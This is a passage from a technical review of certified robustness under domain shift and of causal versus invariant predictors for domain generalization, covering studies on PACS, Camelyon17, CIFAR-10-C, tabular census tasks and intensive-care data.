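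The pretraining may explain this result. The network had learned from over a million photographs before it saw PACS, so photographs were hardly an unseen domain. With only four styles to compare, one such exception is enough to obscure a correlation. But FID also has a general weakness as a predictor, because it measures every visual difference between two sets of images, whether or not the classifier depends on that difference.

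### An unseen hospital

Alhamoud and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell whether a tissue image contains a tumour, using Camelyon17 images from four hospitals, and certified them on images from a fifth. For pixel changes, certified accuracy dropped four times as much as on PACS. If this compares with the 6% fall in ACR on PACS, the loss on Camelyon17 was about 24%.

Some of the certified robustness to pixel changes and to scaling carried over to the new hospital. The certified radii for rotation stayed almost constant in the old hospitals and the new one. Tissue has no natural upright position, and the label depends on a small region in the centre of the image, so a rotated image looks like any other.

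The large drop in certified robustness is surprising because a normally trained network's accuracy fell only from 97.5% on images from the training hospitals to 93.6% on images from the new one. Smaller certified radii must therefore account for most of the lost robustness, unless noise reduces accuracy much more on the new hospital's images.

Adversarially trained networks, which have no certificates, show the same pattern. Alhamoud and colleagues attacked them with AutoAttack, allowing each pixel to change by up to 2/255 of its range. The last column here is accuracy under attack divided by ordinary accuracy, which gives the share of correct answers that withstand the attack. OfficeHome contains everyday objects in four styles, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs.

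| Data set | Ordinary accuracy, source → target | Accuracy under attack, source → target | Correct answers that withstand attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8% → 75.3% | 76.0% → 56.7% | 82% → 75% |
| OfficeHome | 72.0% → 52.2% | 52.3% → 34.0% | 73% → 65% |
| VLCS | 79.7% → 69.2% | 58.8% → 47.1% | 74% → 68% |
| Terra Incognita | 71.6% → 27.5% | 52.9% → 4.0% | 74% → 14% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.3% → 91.4% | 83.3% → 61.0% | 87% → 67% |

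On the first three data sets, the networks lose mainly accuracy, and the answers that remain correct are almost as stable as before. On data from the new hospital, they keep their accuracy but lose stability, which a test of ordinary accuracy alone would have missed. They lose both on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different locations.

Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that more robustness in the source domains brings more robustness in the target. This was true when they compared training methods on one data set. On PACS, for example, a stronger method called TRADES raised accuracy under attack to 79.9% in the source styles and 58.0% in the target. But robustness in the source domains is not enough to predict the level in a new domain. The OfficeHome and Terra Incognita networks had similar robustness in their source domains, at about 52% and 53%, but 34% and 4% in the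 target. *OODRobustBench* (2024), a larger benchmark of uncertified defences, similarly reports that robustness generalizes poorly to new distributions, although robustness on those distributions correlates strongly with robustness on familiar data.

### Fog and low contrast

Changing the hospital or drawing style may change the causal factors as well as the spurious ones. For instance, a sketched dog has a simpler outline than a photographed one. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2022) studied a cleaner case in *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, where they certified smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, at five levels of severity. Fog doesn't change the object or its label, so the causal factors keep the same distribution and the same relation to the label. If predictions and radii depended only on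 those factors, certified accuracy would not change.

The average certified radius (ACR), which here counts misclassified inputs as zero, fell under every corruption. Sun, Mehra and colleagues sorted the corruptions by spatial frequency. High-frequency corruptions, such as pixel noise, change fine detail, while low-frequency ones, such as fog, change large areas smoothly. At the highest severity, the ACR averaged over the five low-frequency corruptions fell by up to 54%.

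The detailed results of Sun, Mehra and colleagues show how uneven the damage was. The "Consistency" method, also a baseline for GLEAN, penalizes differences between a model's predictions on noisy copies of the same image.

| Data and training method | Original images | Average over all corruptions | Brightness | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.439 | 0.187 | 0.137 |
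| CIFAR-10, MACER | 0.539 | 0.426 | 0.477 | 0.232 | 0.185 |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.485 | 0.235 | 0.185 |
| CIFAR-10, FourierMix | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.517 | 0.275 | 0.220 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 0.600 | 0.256 | 0.419 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| ImageNet, Consistency | 0.736 | 0.395 | 0.551 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
| ImageNet, FourierMix | 0.751 | 0.399 | 0.544 | 0.041 | 0.073 |

With ordinary noise training on CIFAR-10, fog lowers the average certified radius (ACR) by 59% and low contrast lowers it by 70%, while a change in brightness lowers it by only 5%. On ImageNet, fog reduces the ACR to almost zero.

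Qiao and colleagues cite this work as evidence that certified robustness degrades in new domains, and attribute the degradation to spurious correlations. That explanation does not fit these data, because the corruptions affect every class alike and so do not reverse any correlation between a spurious feature and the label. An invariance penalty like GLEAN's would have nothing to penalize unless some training domains were foggy.

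### The frequency explanation

To check that the problem was not limited to CIFAR-10-C, Sun, Mehra and colleagues ran a Fourier analysis in which they added a wave of a single frequency to every test image, certified the results, and repeated this for each frequency. The wave had an ℓ2 size of 4, far above the largest radius that smoothing can certify at σ = 0.25, so a changed prediction does not violate any certificate. For all three training methods they tested, the ACR stayed high at high frequencies but fell below 0.3 at low and middle frequencies.

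They trace this to the noise used in training. Most of the energy in natural images is in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise has the same energy at every frequency. Relative to the image, the noise is therefore strongest in the fine detail. A network trained on noisy images learns to ignore fine detail and has to rely on the large, smooth structures that fog changes.

Their remedy, FourierMix, alters the training images at all frequencies in proportion:

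1. Split the image into waves.
2. Multiply the strength of each wave by a random factor around 1, and shift its position slightly.
3. Reassemble the image and blend it with the original and with geometrically transformed copies.

A penalty then trains the network to make the same prediction for all versions of an image and their noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, the average ACR under corruption rises from 0.363 with ordinary noise training to 0.460. But the Consistency method reaches 0.439 without Fourier operations, so most of the gain comes from penalizing inconsistent predictions. FourierMix helps more where corruption does the most damage, raising the ACR under fog from 0.235 to 0.275, but this is still only about half the ACR on clear images. On ImageNet, the average gain over Consistency is negligible (0.399 against 0.395), and the ACR under fog is still 95% lower than on the original images.

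Two other remedies did worse. AutoAugment, a collection of automatically selected image manipulations, raised the average ACR on CIFAR-10-C from 0.363 to 0.372 but lowered it from 0.314 to 0.304 on a set of ten other corruptions. Sun, Mehra and colleagues attribute the difference to the overlap between AutoAugment's manipulations and the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. They also tried adapting the classifier to each corruption with 500 unlabelled images, which slightly lowered the average ACR. The smoothing theorem requires a fixed base classifier, so they had to adapt the classifier once in advance instead of continuously.

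### Why invariance to contrast shrinks the radius

Training noise can't be the whole explanation, because certification methods that don't use it have the same weakness. Interval bound propagation represents a perturbed image as a range of values for each pixel and computes, layer by layer, which outputs are possible. Sun, Mehra and colleagues tested a version of it on a small network at radius 0.25. The network's robust accuracy fell from 39.1% on the original images to 24.9% under low-frequency corruptions, a loss of about a third. A smoothed classifier with the same architecture lost a similar share, falling from 65.0% to 42.8%.

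Brightness also doesn't fit the frequency explanation, because it has the lowest frequency of all the corruptions but does almost no harm. Distances between images better explain why brightness and contrast differ. Adding the same amount to every pixel leaves the distance between any two images unchanged. Lowering contrast, which fog also does, pulls images together. If every pixel moves halfway to mid-grey, all distances are halved.

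As in the earlier one-pixel example, even a classifier perfectly invariant to contrast must have smaller radii on low-contrast images. If its prediction first changes at a distance of 0.8 from an image, the certified radius after halving the contrast can be at most 0.4. This applies to any certificate that measures pixel distance.

Sun, Mehra and colleagues regard the fall in ACR as a shortcoming of the certified methods. They argue that the corruptions are not too difficult, since empirically robust models stay accurate at all severities. But they had selected those models for their performance on CIFAR-10-C, and the models' accuracy shows that the images are still recognizable, not that large radii are possible. The gains from FourierMix show that better training can recover part of the loss. It is unclear how much of the rest is unavoidable, because the study does not report ordinary accuracy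 on the corrupted images, which would separate wrong answers from small radii.

The fog case therefore shows that shared causal factors are not enough to preserve certified radii. The earlier positive result also depends on assumptions about the encoder and where the noise is added.

### A domain shift inside the defence

A shift can also arise within the certification procedure. Training a large classifier on noisy images is expensive, so some researchers keep an existing classifier and put a denoiser in front of it. The denoiser is usually a diffusion model, a network trained to estimate the noise in an image. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, point out that its errors give the classifier a kind of image it has never seen. If the added noise is σε and the denoiser estimates it as σε̃, the classifier receives

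x + σ(ε − ε̃)

instead of x. On CIFAR-10, the distance between the original and denoised images grew with σ. The certificate is still valid, since denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier, but the errors lower pA and therefore the radius.

Hedayatnia and colleagues search for the noise that produces the most misleading denoised images and train the classifier on those images. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 1 was 23.0% with the unmodified classifier, 42.8% after training on randomly chosen denoised images, and 46.6% with their method. On ImageNet the figures were 54%, 59% and 64%, but they certified only 100 images, so their method's advantage over random selection there is five images.

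Training could repair much of the damage here because the engineers can generate as much shifted data as they like. All these tests used the standard test sets. In a new hospital, the denoiser would receive unfamiliar images, and its estimates could get worse in ways the classifier wasn't trained for.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (November 2026) proposes certifying an ellipsoid around an input instead of a ball. It is motivated by the gap between a small ball of pixel changes and the variation people want a model to tolerate. The method uses neighbouring data points to estimate how images vary around the input, and shapes the noise to match. Rescaling the directions turns this noise into the ordinary kind, so the standard theorem applies. The ellipsoid could extend further towards a foggy version of the image than a ball does, but only if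 the neighbouring data already vary in that direction.

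## Field comparisons of causal and invariant predictors

On PACS, certified classifiers lost robustness in an unseen style mainly because they lost accuracy. A predictor that uses only causal factors should lose less accuracy if the invariance assumption holds. Several studies have tested such predictors on data from new domains, without an attacker. None measures certified radii, so their results concern only one part of certified accuracy, the share of correct answers.

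Invariance arguments are about achieving low error in the worst domain, which is different from low average error. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) consider new domains that may change the direct causes of a label by any amount but leave the mechanism that produces the label unchanged. They state that no predictor has a lower worst-case error over all such domains than one that uses all the direct causes. This causal predictor can still be less accurate than other predictors in every domain that researchers test.

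### Ordinary training on image benchmarks

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty domain generalization algorithms, but had tested them on different data and chosen the settings in different ways. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common testbed, DomainBed, and compared nine algorithms, including ordinary training and IRM, on seven image collections. Within each collection, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn and trained on the others. They tried 20 random choices of settings for every algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

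They found that ordinary training, with a modern network and data augmentation, was as good as the best of the other algorithms. The table compares the percentage accuracy of ordinary training with the best earlier published result on four of the collections. The last two columns give each method's lowest accuracy on any held-out domain.

| Data set | Average: ordinary training | Average: best earlier result | Worst domain: ordinary training | Worst domain: best earlier result |
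|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.2 | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 84.5 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 75.9 | 63.3 | 67.6 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 65.5 | 53.4 | 52.3 |

Ordinary training had the higher average on all four datasets, but the earlier methods did better in the worst domain on PACS and VLCS. Most earlier work on those two datasets used a smaller network, which probably explains some of the difference in averages.

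Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also pointed out that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The usual rule picks the settings that do best on held-out images from the training domains. On coloured MNIST, this favours networks that use colour. The alternative is to choose on the test domain, which nobody can do in practice. *SAND-mask* (2021), which proposes another algorithm, reports that with ordinary training, choosing on the test domain raises accuracy from 51.5% to 57.8% on coloured MNIST, from 46.1% to 53.0% on Terra Incognita, and from 66.6% to 68.7% on average over all seven collections. That 2.1-point average gain is larger than many of the improvements reported for new algorithms.

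Some later methods directly target accuracy in the worst domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports a method that was competitive in average accuracy but had the highest worst-domain accuracy of the methods compared. A benchmark that ranks methods by average accuracy would not show this advantage.

### Causal features in sixteen tabular tasks

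Image benchmarks test algorithms that try to find causal factors, so a poor result could mean either that the algorithm failed to find them or that they don't help. Nastl and Hardt separated these possibilities by using tables of personal data, where a person can judge each feature. They chose 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and sorted the features with the help of published research and a medical practitioner:

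- A causal feature almost certainly affects the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature.
- An arguably causal feature is either causal in this sense, or plausibly affects the outcome but may also be affected by it.
- An anti-causal feature is almost certainly an effect of the outcome.

One task is to predict whether a person has diabetes, with racial groups as the domains. Four of the 25 features count as causal: sex, education, former smoking and marital status. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can lead to weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal.

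In all 16 tasks, predictors given every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training domain and the new domain, within the margin of error. Predictors using the arguably causal features came next, and those using only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the causal-only predictors did little more than predict the most common label. Using only causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. The drop in accuracy between domains was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks, and with the causal features only in predicting hospital deaths, where the causal-only predictor gave every patient the majority label.

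Surprisingly, adding anti-causal features to the causal features improved accuracy outside the training domain in all five tasks that had them. Used alone, the anti-causal features were no better than a constant answer in the training domain, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly outside it.

On the eight tasks with enough training domains, Nastl and Hardt tested IRM and four related algorithms that search for causes. None beat an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction, which looks for models with the same accuracy in every setting, found causes in only one of six tasks.

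These results are strong evidence against keeping only the causal features in data of this kind, but they do not test the worst-case guarantee. The study reports average accuracy over the held-out data in each task, and those data were not chosen to be as unfavourable as possible. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theory but cast doubt on whether its assumptions hold in such data. They also offer a simple reason why using all the features could work. If domains differ only in how often each combination of features occurs, the best classifier for one domain is the best for all.

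### Missing and misclassified causes

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied directly to Nastl and Hardt in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. For the three tasks where causal predictors trailed furthest behind, they examined how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains. Many of the features whose relation changed most were ones Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal or arguably causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task. For many non-causal features, the relation hardly changed. A direct cause should have a stable relation to the outcome if the data include all the other causes, so either the labels are wrong or the data lack some causes.

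Nastl and Hardt had anticipated the first possibility. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets in each task. Almost none of these sets beat the full feature set. The exception was a task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, where predictors did better outside the training domain without the feature for the skill being tested. That feature is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception does not favour causal predictors.

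Such checks cannot help if a cause is missing from the data. Suppose smokers develop a disease 60% of the time if they have worked with asbestos and 20% of the time if they haven't, but the data record only smoking. If three-quarters of smokers in one region have worked with asbestos, and a quarter in another, the risk for smokers is 50% in the first region and 30% in the second. The probability of disease given the recorded cause differs between the regions even though the biological mechanism is the same. A record of each person's occupation would help a predictor, even though a job title does not cause the disease.

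Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) develop this explanation in *When Shift Happens* for hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that affect both the features and the outcome. A confounder can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Suppose the outcome equals X − 2U, where U is hidden and also raises X. In one region X and U both average 0, and in another they both average 10. If U varies little within a region, the outcome rises with X in each. But the average outcome falls from 0 in the first region to −10 in the second, so a regression on the pooled data gives X a negative coefficient.

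In a simulation of this kind, Reddy and colleagues found that IRM, V-REx (which penalizes differences in error between training domains) and group distributionally robust optimization all behaved like ordinary regression and got the direction wrong. Giving the model summary statistics of X for each domain recovered the right direction, and adding a feature that carries information about U improved predictions further. They also prove that when hidden confounders shift, good prediction requires relations specific to each domain as well as invariant ones.

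This account explains why anti-causal and other non-causal features help, since they can stand in for variables missing from the data. It also weakens the case that certified accuracy carries over in such data, because P(Y|C) could differ in the next region even if an encoder extracted every recorded cause perfectly. A stand-in for the hidden variable would reduce the problem only while its relation to that variable stays the same.

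### How strong a shift has to be

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a shift that favours the causal predictor. The outcome is

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, and s is 1 in the training data. With s = 1 in the test data, a regression on all features did better than one on x alone. With s = −1, it did worse.

Let v be the variance of b·r, let the noise have variance 1, and assume that x and r are independent. With unlimited data, the predictor that uses everything has a squared error of 1 + (1 − s)²v, and the one that uses x alone has 1 + s²v. The two errors are equal at s = 0.5, and the predictor that uses everything does better above that value. The table gives the errors for v = 1.

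| s in the new domain | All features | Causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

If s is above 0.5 in every new domain, the predictor that uses all features does better in each of them, even though the causal predictor has the lower worst-case error over the whole table. Most published comparisons may fall in that range. The simulation shows what happens when some features are unstable, but it illustrates causality poorly because the equation, as written, makes r a cause of y too, with an effect that changes between domains.

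Salaudeen et al. (2024) argue in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a data set can test causal methods only if its spurious correlations reverse in the new domain, or become weak enough relative to the noise. In benchmarks with such a reversal, accuracy in the training domain no longer reliably predicts accuracy in the new one. Coloured MNIST is built to meet this requirement.

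Researchers can test which predictor suits a new domain if they have some labelled data from it. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, ask how much data that takes. Their example is predicting skin cancer from its causes and symptoms in a population with a different skin tone. One symptom's relation to the cancer changes in the new population, and a second symptom's relation may or may not change. One candidate predictor uses only the causes, and another adds the second symptom.

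For linear regression with plenty of source data, they prove that the number of labelled target examples required is roughly log(M)/Δ, where M is the number of candidates and Δ is how much lower the best candidate's error is. If two candidates' errors differ by 0.01, they need on the order of 100 examples. No method can reliably manage with far fewer, and simple cross-validation may need on the order of 10,000. Larger shifts in the causal mechanisms produce larger differences between the candidates, which makes causal knowledge more valuable and easier to exploit. Kostin and colleagues add that guarding against the worst possible domain can reduce accuracy in the one domain where people will use the model.

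### Intensive-care data

Hospitals differ in treatment policies, equipment and patients, so their data are a more demanding test than census tables. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 400,000 patients in nine databases from three continents to predict circulatory failure and kidney injury, as well as the blood levels of lactate and creatinine that help doctors diagnose these conditions.

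In one example, drugs that raise blood pressure should have the same effect on blood pressure everywhere. But doctors give them to severely ill patients, so the drugs also correlate with death, and this correlation depends on each hospital's policy.

Anchor regression keeps all the features and penalizes a predictor whose average error differs between databases. For database e with n_e patients, the loss is

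n_e × (variance of the errors + γ × (average error)²).

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary regression. Suppose predictor A has an error variance of 1.0 and average errors of 0.4 and −0.4 in two databases, while predictor B has a variance of 1.2 and average errors of 0.1 and −0.1. A has the lower loss per patient under ordinary regression, at 1.16 against 1.21 for B. With γ = 4, B has the lower loss, at 1.24 against 1.64 for A. The losses at γ = 4 equal the squared errors the two predictors would have in databases where their average errors were twice as large. For linear models, anchor regression minimizes the worst-case error over new domains that differ in the same ways as the training domains, but by a larger amount set by γ.

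Londschien and colleagues extended anchor regression to decision trees, which lack its worst-case guarantee. They reserved the three most dissimilar databases for testing: one of children in China, one of patients with a suspected infection, and one with sparser records from hospitals around Chicago. The anchor methods improved performance in new databases, with the largest gains in the most dissimilar ones, where a worst-case method should help most. Earlier work on intensive-care data had found little benefit from other domain generalization methods. The gains from anchor methods do not support using causal features alone, because anchor regression deliberately does not discard the others entirely.

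Londschien and colleagues also describe how outside data becomes less useful as a hospital collects its own. A hospital with very few local patients should use the outside model unchanged. One with more patients should refit that model, and one with enough can train on its own data alone.

*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares a version of the cDEEP model that uses only causal variables with one that uses all 39 variables. The model predicts six outcomes, such as kidney injury and sepsis, up to 24 hours ahead. For each outcome, an algorithm selected 17 to 27 of the variables as direct causes. The researchers trained the model on patients aged 75 or younger and tested it on about 52,000 older patients.

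In most cases, the causal-only version of cDEEP matched or beat IRM, V-REx and group distributionally robust optimization, which all used every variable. A version of cDEEP fine-tuned on every variable did better still. Cheng and colleagues prove that the causal-only version is optimal in the worst case, and explain the fine-tuned version's advantage by saying that non-causal variables may carry information that the causal ones miss. Splitting the data by year of admission led to similar conclusions.

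However, their algorithm counts a variable as a cause if changing it changes the network's prediction, which is closer to a test of predictive usefulness than of causation. For kidney injury, it selected creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood because the kidneys are failing. The "causal" version therefore probably includes effects of the illness as well as causes, so its good results are weak evidence of how well causes alone would predict.

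A third study, *DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tries to remove associations that arise from which patients a hospital enrols. For example, if a clinic's sick patients are older than its healthy ones, a model may treat age as evidence of disease. In simulations, the researchers measured how well a model ranks patients by disease state, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The correction lowered the score from 0.995 to 0.880 when the training pattern was stronger at the new hospital, but raised it from 0.043 to 0.883 when the pattern was reversed.

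These scores depend on giving the model the true underlying variables. When an encoder had to learn them from data, the corrected model scored only 0.118 under reversal, although the encoder's output still contained most of the information about the disease.

Zhu and colleagues tested DISCERN on real patients by training it on one intensive-care database and predicting deaths in another, in both directions. The same scale here measures how well a model ranks patients by risk of death. DISCERN scored 0.818 and 0.812 in the two directions, compared with 0.782 and 0.777 for ordinary training with the same network. But ordinary training with other networks reached 0.808 and 0.792, so changing the network alone produced a good part of the gain. A non-causal method reached 0.820 in the first direction. Zhu and colleagues call the results exploratory because they had looked at some of the test data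 earlier in development.

### Causal structure as a preference

Causal knowledge can also guide a model without excluding any features. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates a causal graph, then builds new features by combining existing ones, favouring combinations that involve likely causes. The system keeps every original feature and can choose other combinations if they work better on validation data.

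CAFE was tested on Folktables, a collection of US census data, against the raw features and GRFG, a similar system without causal guidance. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and balance missed cases against false alarms.

| Shift | Raw features: home → away | GRFG: home → away | CAFE: home → away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.811 → 0.688 | 0.812 → 0.633 | 0.799 → 0.737 |
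| Employment, California to Texas | 0.809 → 0.666 | 0.750 → 0.392 | 0.804 → 0.765 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.688 → 0.597 | 0.757 → 0.371 | 0.789 → 0.721 |

CAFE performed best on the new domain in all three cases. In the two shifts between states, it did slightly worse than the raw features on the training domain, so its lead on the new domain comes from greater stability. In the shift from 2014 to 2018, it was already ten points ahead on the training domain, which accounts for most of its twelve-point lead on the new one.

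These findings are compatible with Nastl and Hardt's, although several of their tasks use the same census survey. Nastl and Hardt tested whether discarding non-causal features helps, while CAFE keeps those features and uses the causal graph to decide which new ones to build. Three shifts are too few to support conclusions about the worst case, but Malarkkan and colleagues also looked for conditions in which CAFE's advantage disappears. When they hid true causes in data simulated from an industrial process, CAFE's lead over GRFG was 4.3% with one cause missing and 1.2% with three missing. In another test, they altered the relation between the causes and the outcome, and CAFE lost its lead at the largest alteration. Both results fit the explanation that causal predictors perform worse than expected because some causes are hidden.

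### Different degrees of the same shift

All these comparisons test a shift at whatever strength occurs in the data. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, varied the strength systematically by adding noise to MNIST digits at ten levels. Each level raises the standard deviation of the noise by 0.08, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They trained networks on clean and level-1 images, using ordinary training and more than 20 other algorithms. The noise does not change which digit a person wrote, so the causal factors stay the same at every level.

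The table gives accuracies in percent for the networks that did best at level 4 under each algorithm. Mixup trains on blends of pairs of images.

| Algorithm | Small network: levels 4, 5, 6 | ResNet-50: levels 4, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.8, 47.7, 26.5 | 97.4, 84.0, 54.8 |
| IRM | 78.7, 57.6, 38.0 | 95.7, 82.4, 56.6 |
| V-REx | 90.1, 74.3, 53.4 | 64.6, 32.1, 17.4 |
| Mixup | 93.2, 84.1, 69.2 | 85.4, 49.2, 26.6 |

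The small network lost 30 points from level 4 to level 5 under ordinary training and 9 under Mixup. On that network, ordinary training and IRM look equally good at level 4, but IRM is more than 11 points ahead at level 6. The ranking also depends on the network, since Mixup and V-REx were far better than ordinary training on the small one but far worse on ResNet-50.

Li and colleagues found the same brittleness in photographs with simulated low light. They also adapted CLIP, a large image model that OpenAI had pretrained on varied data, to a new task. Even a mild shift of a kind rare in the pretraining data could lower its accuracy more than that of networks trained from scratch. In some tasks, training on strongly shifted images protected against every milder degree of the shift, but in others it had little effect or even lowered accuracy on the milder ones.
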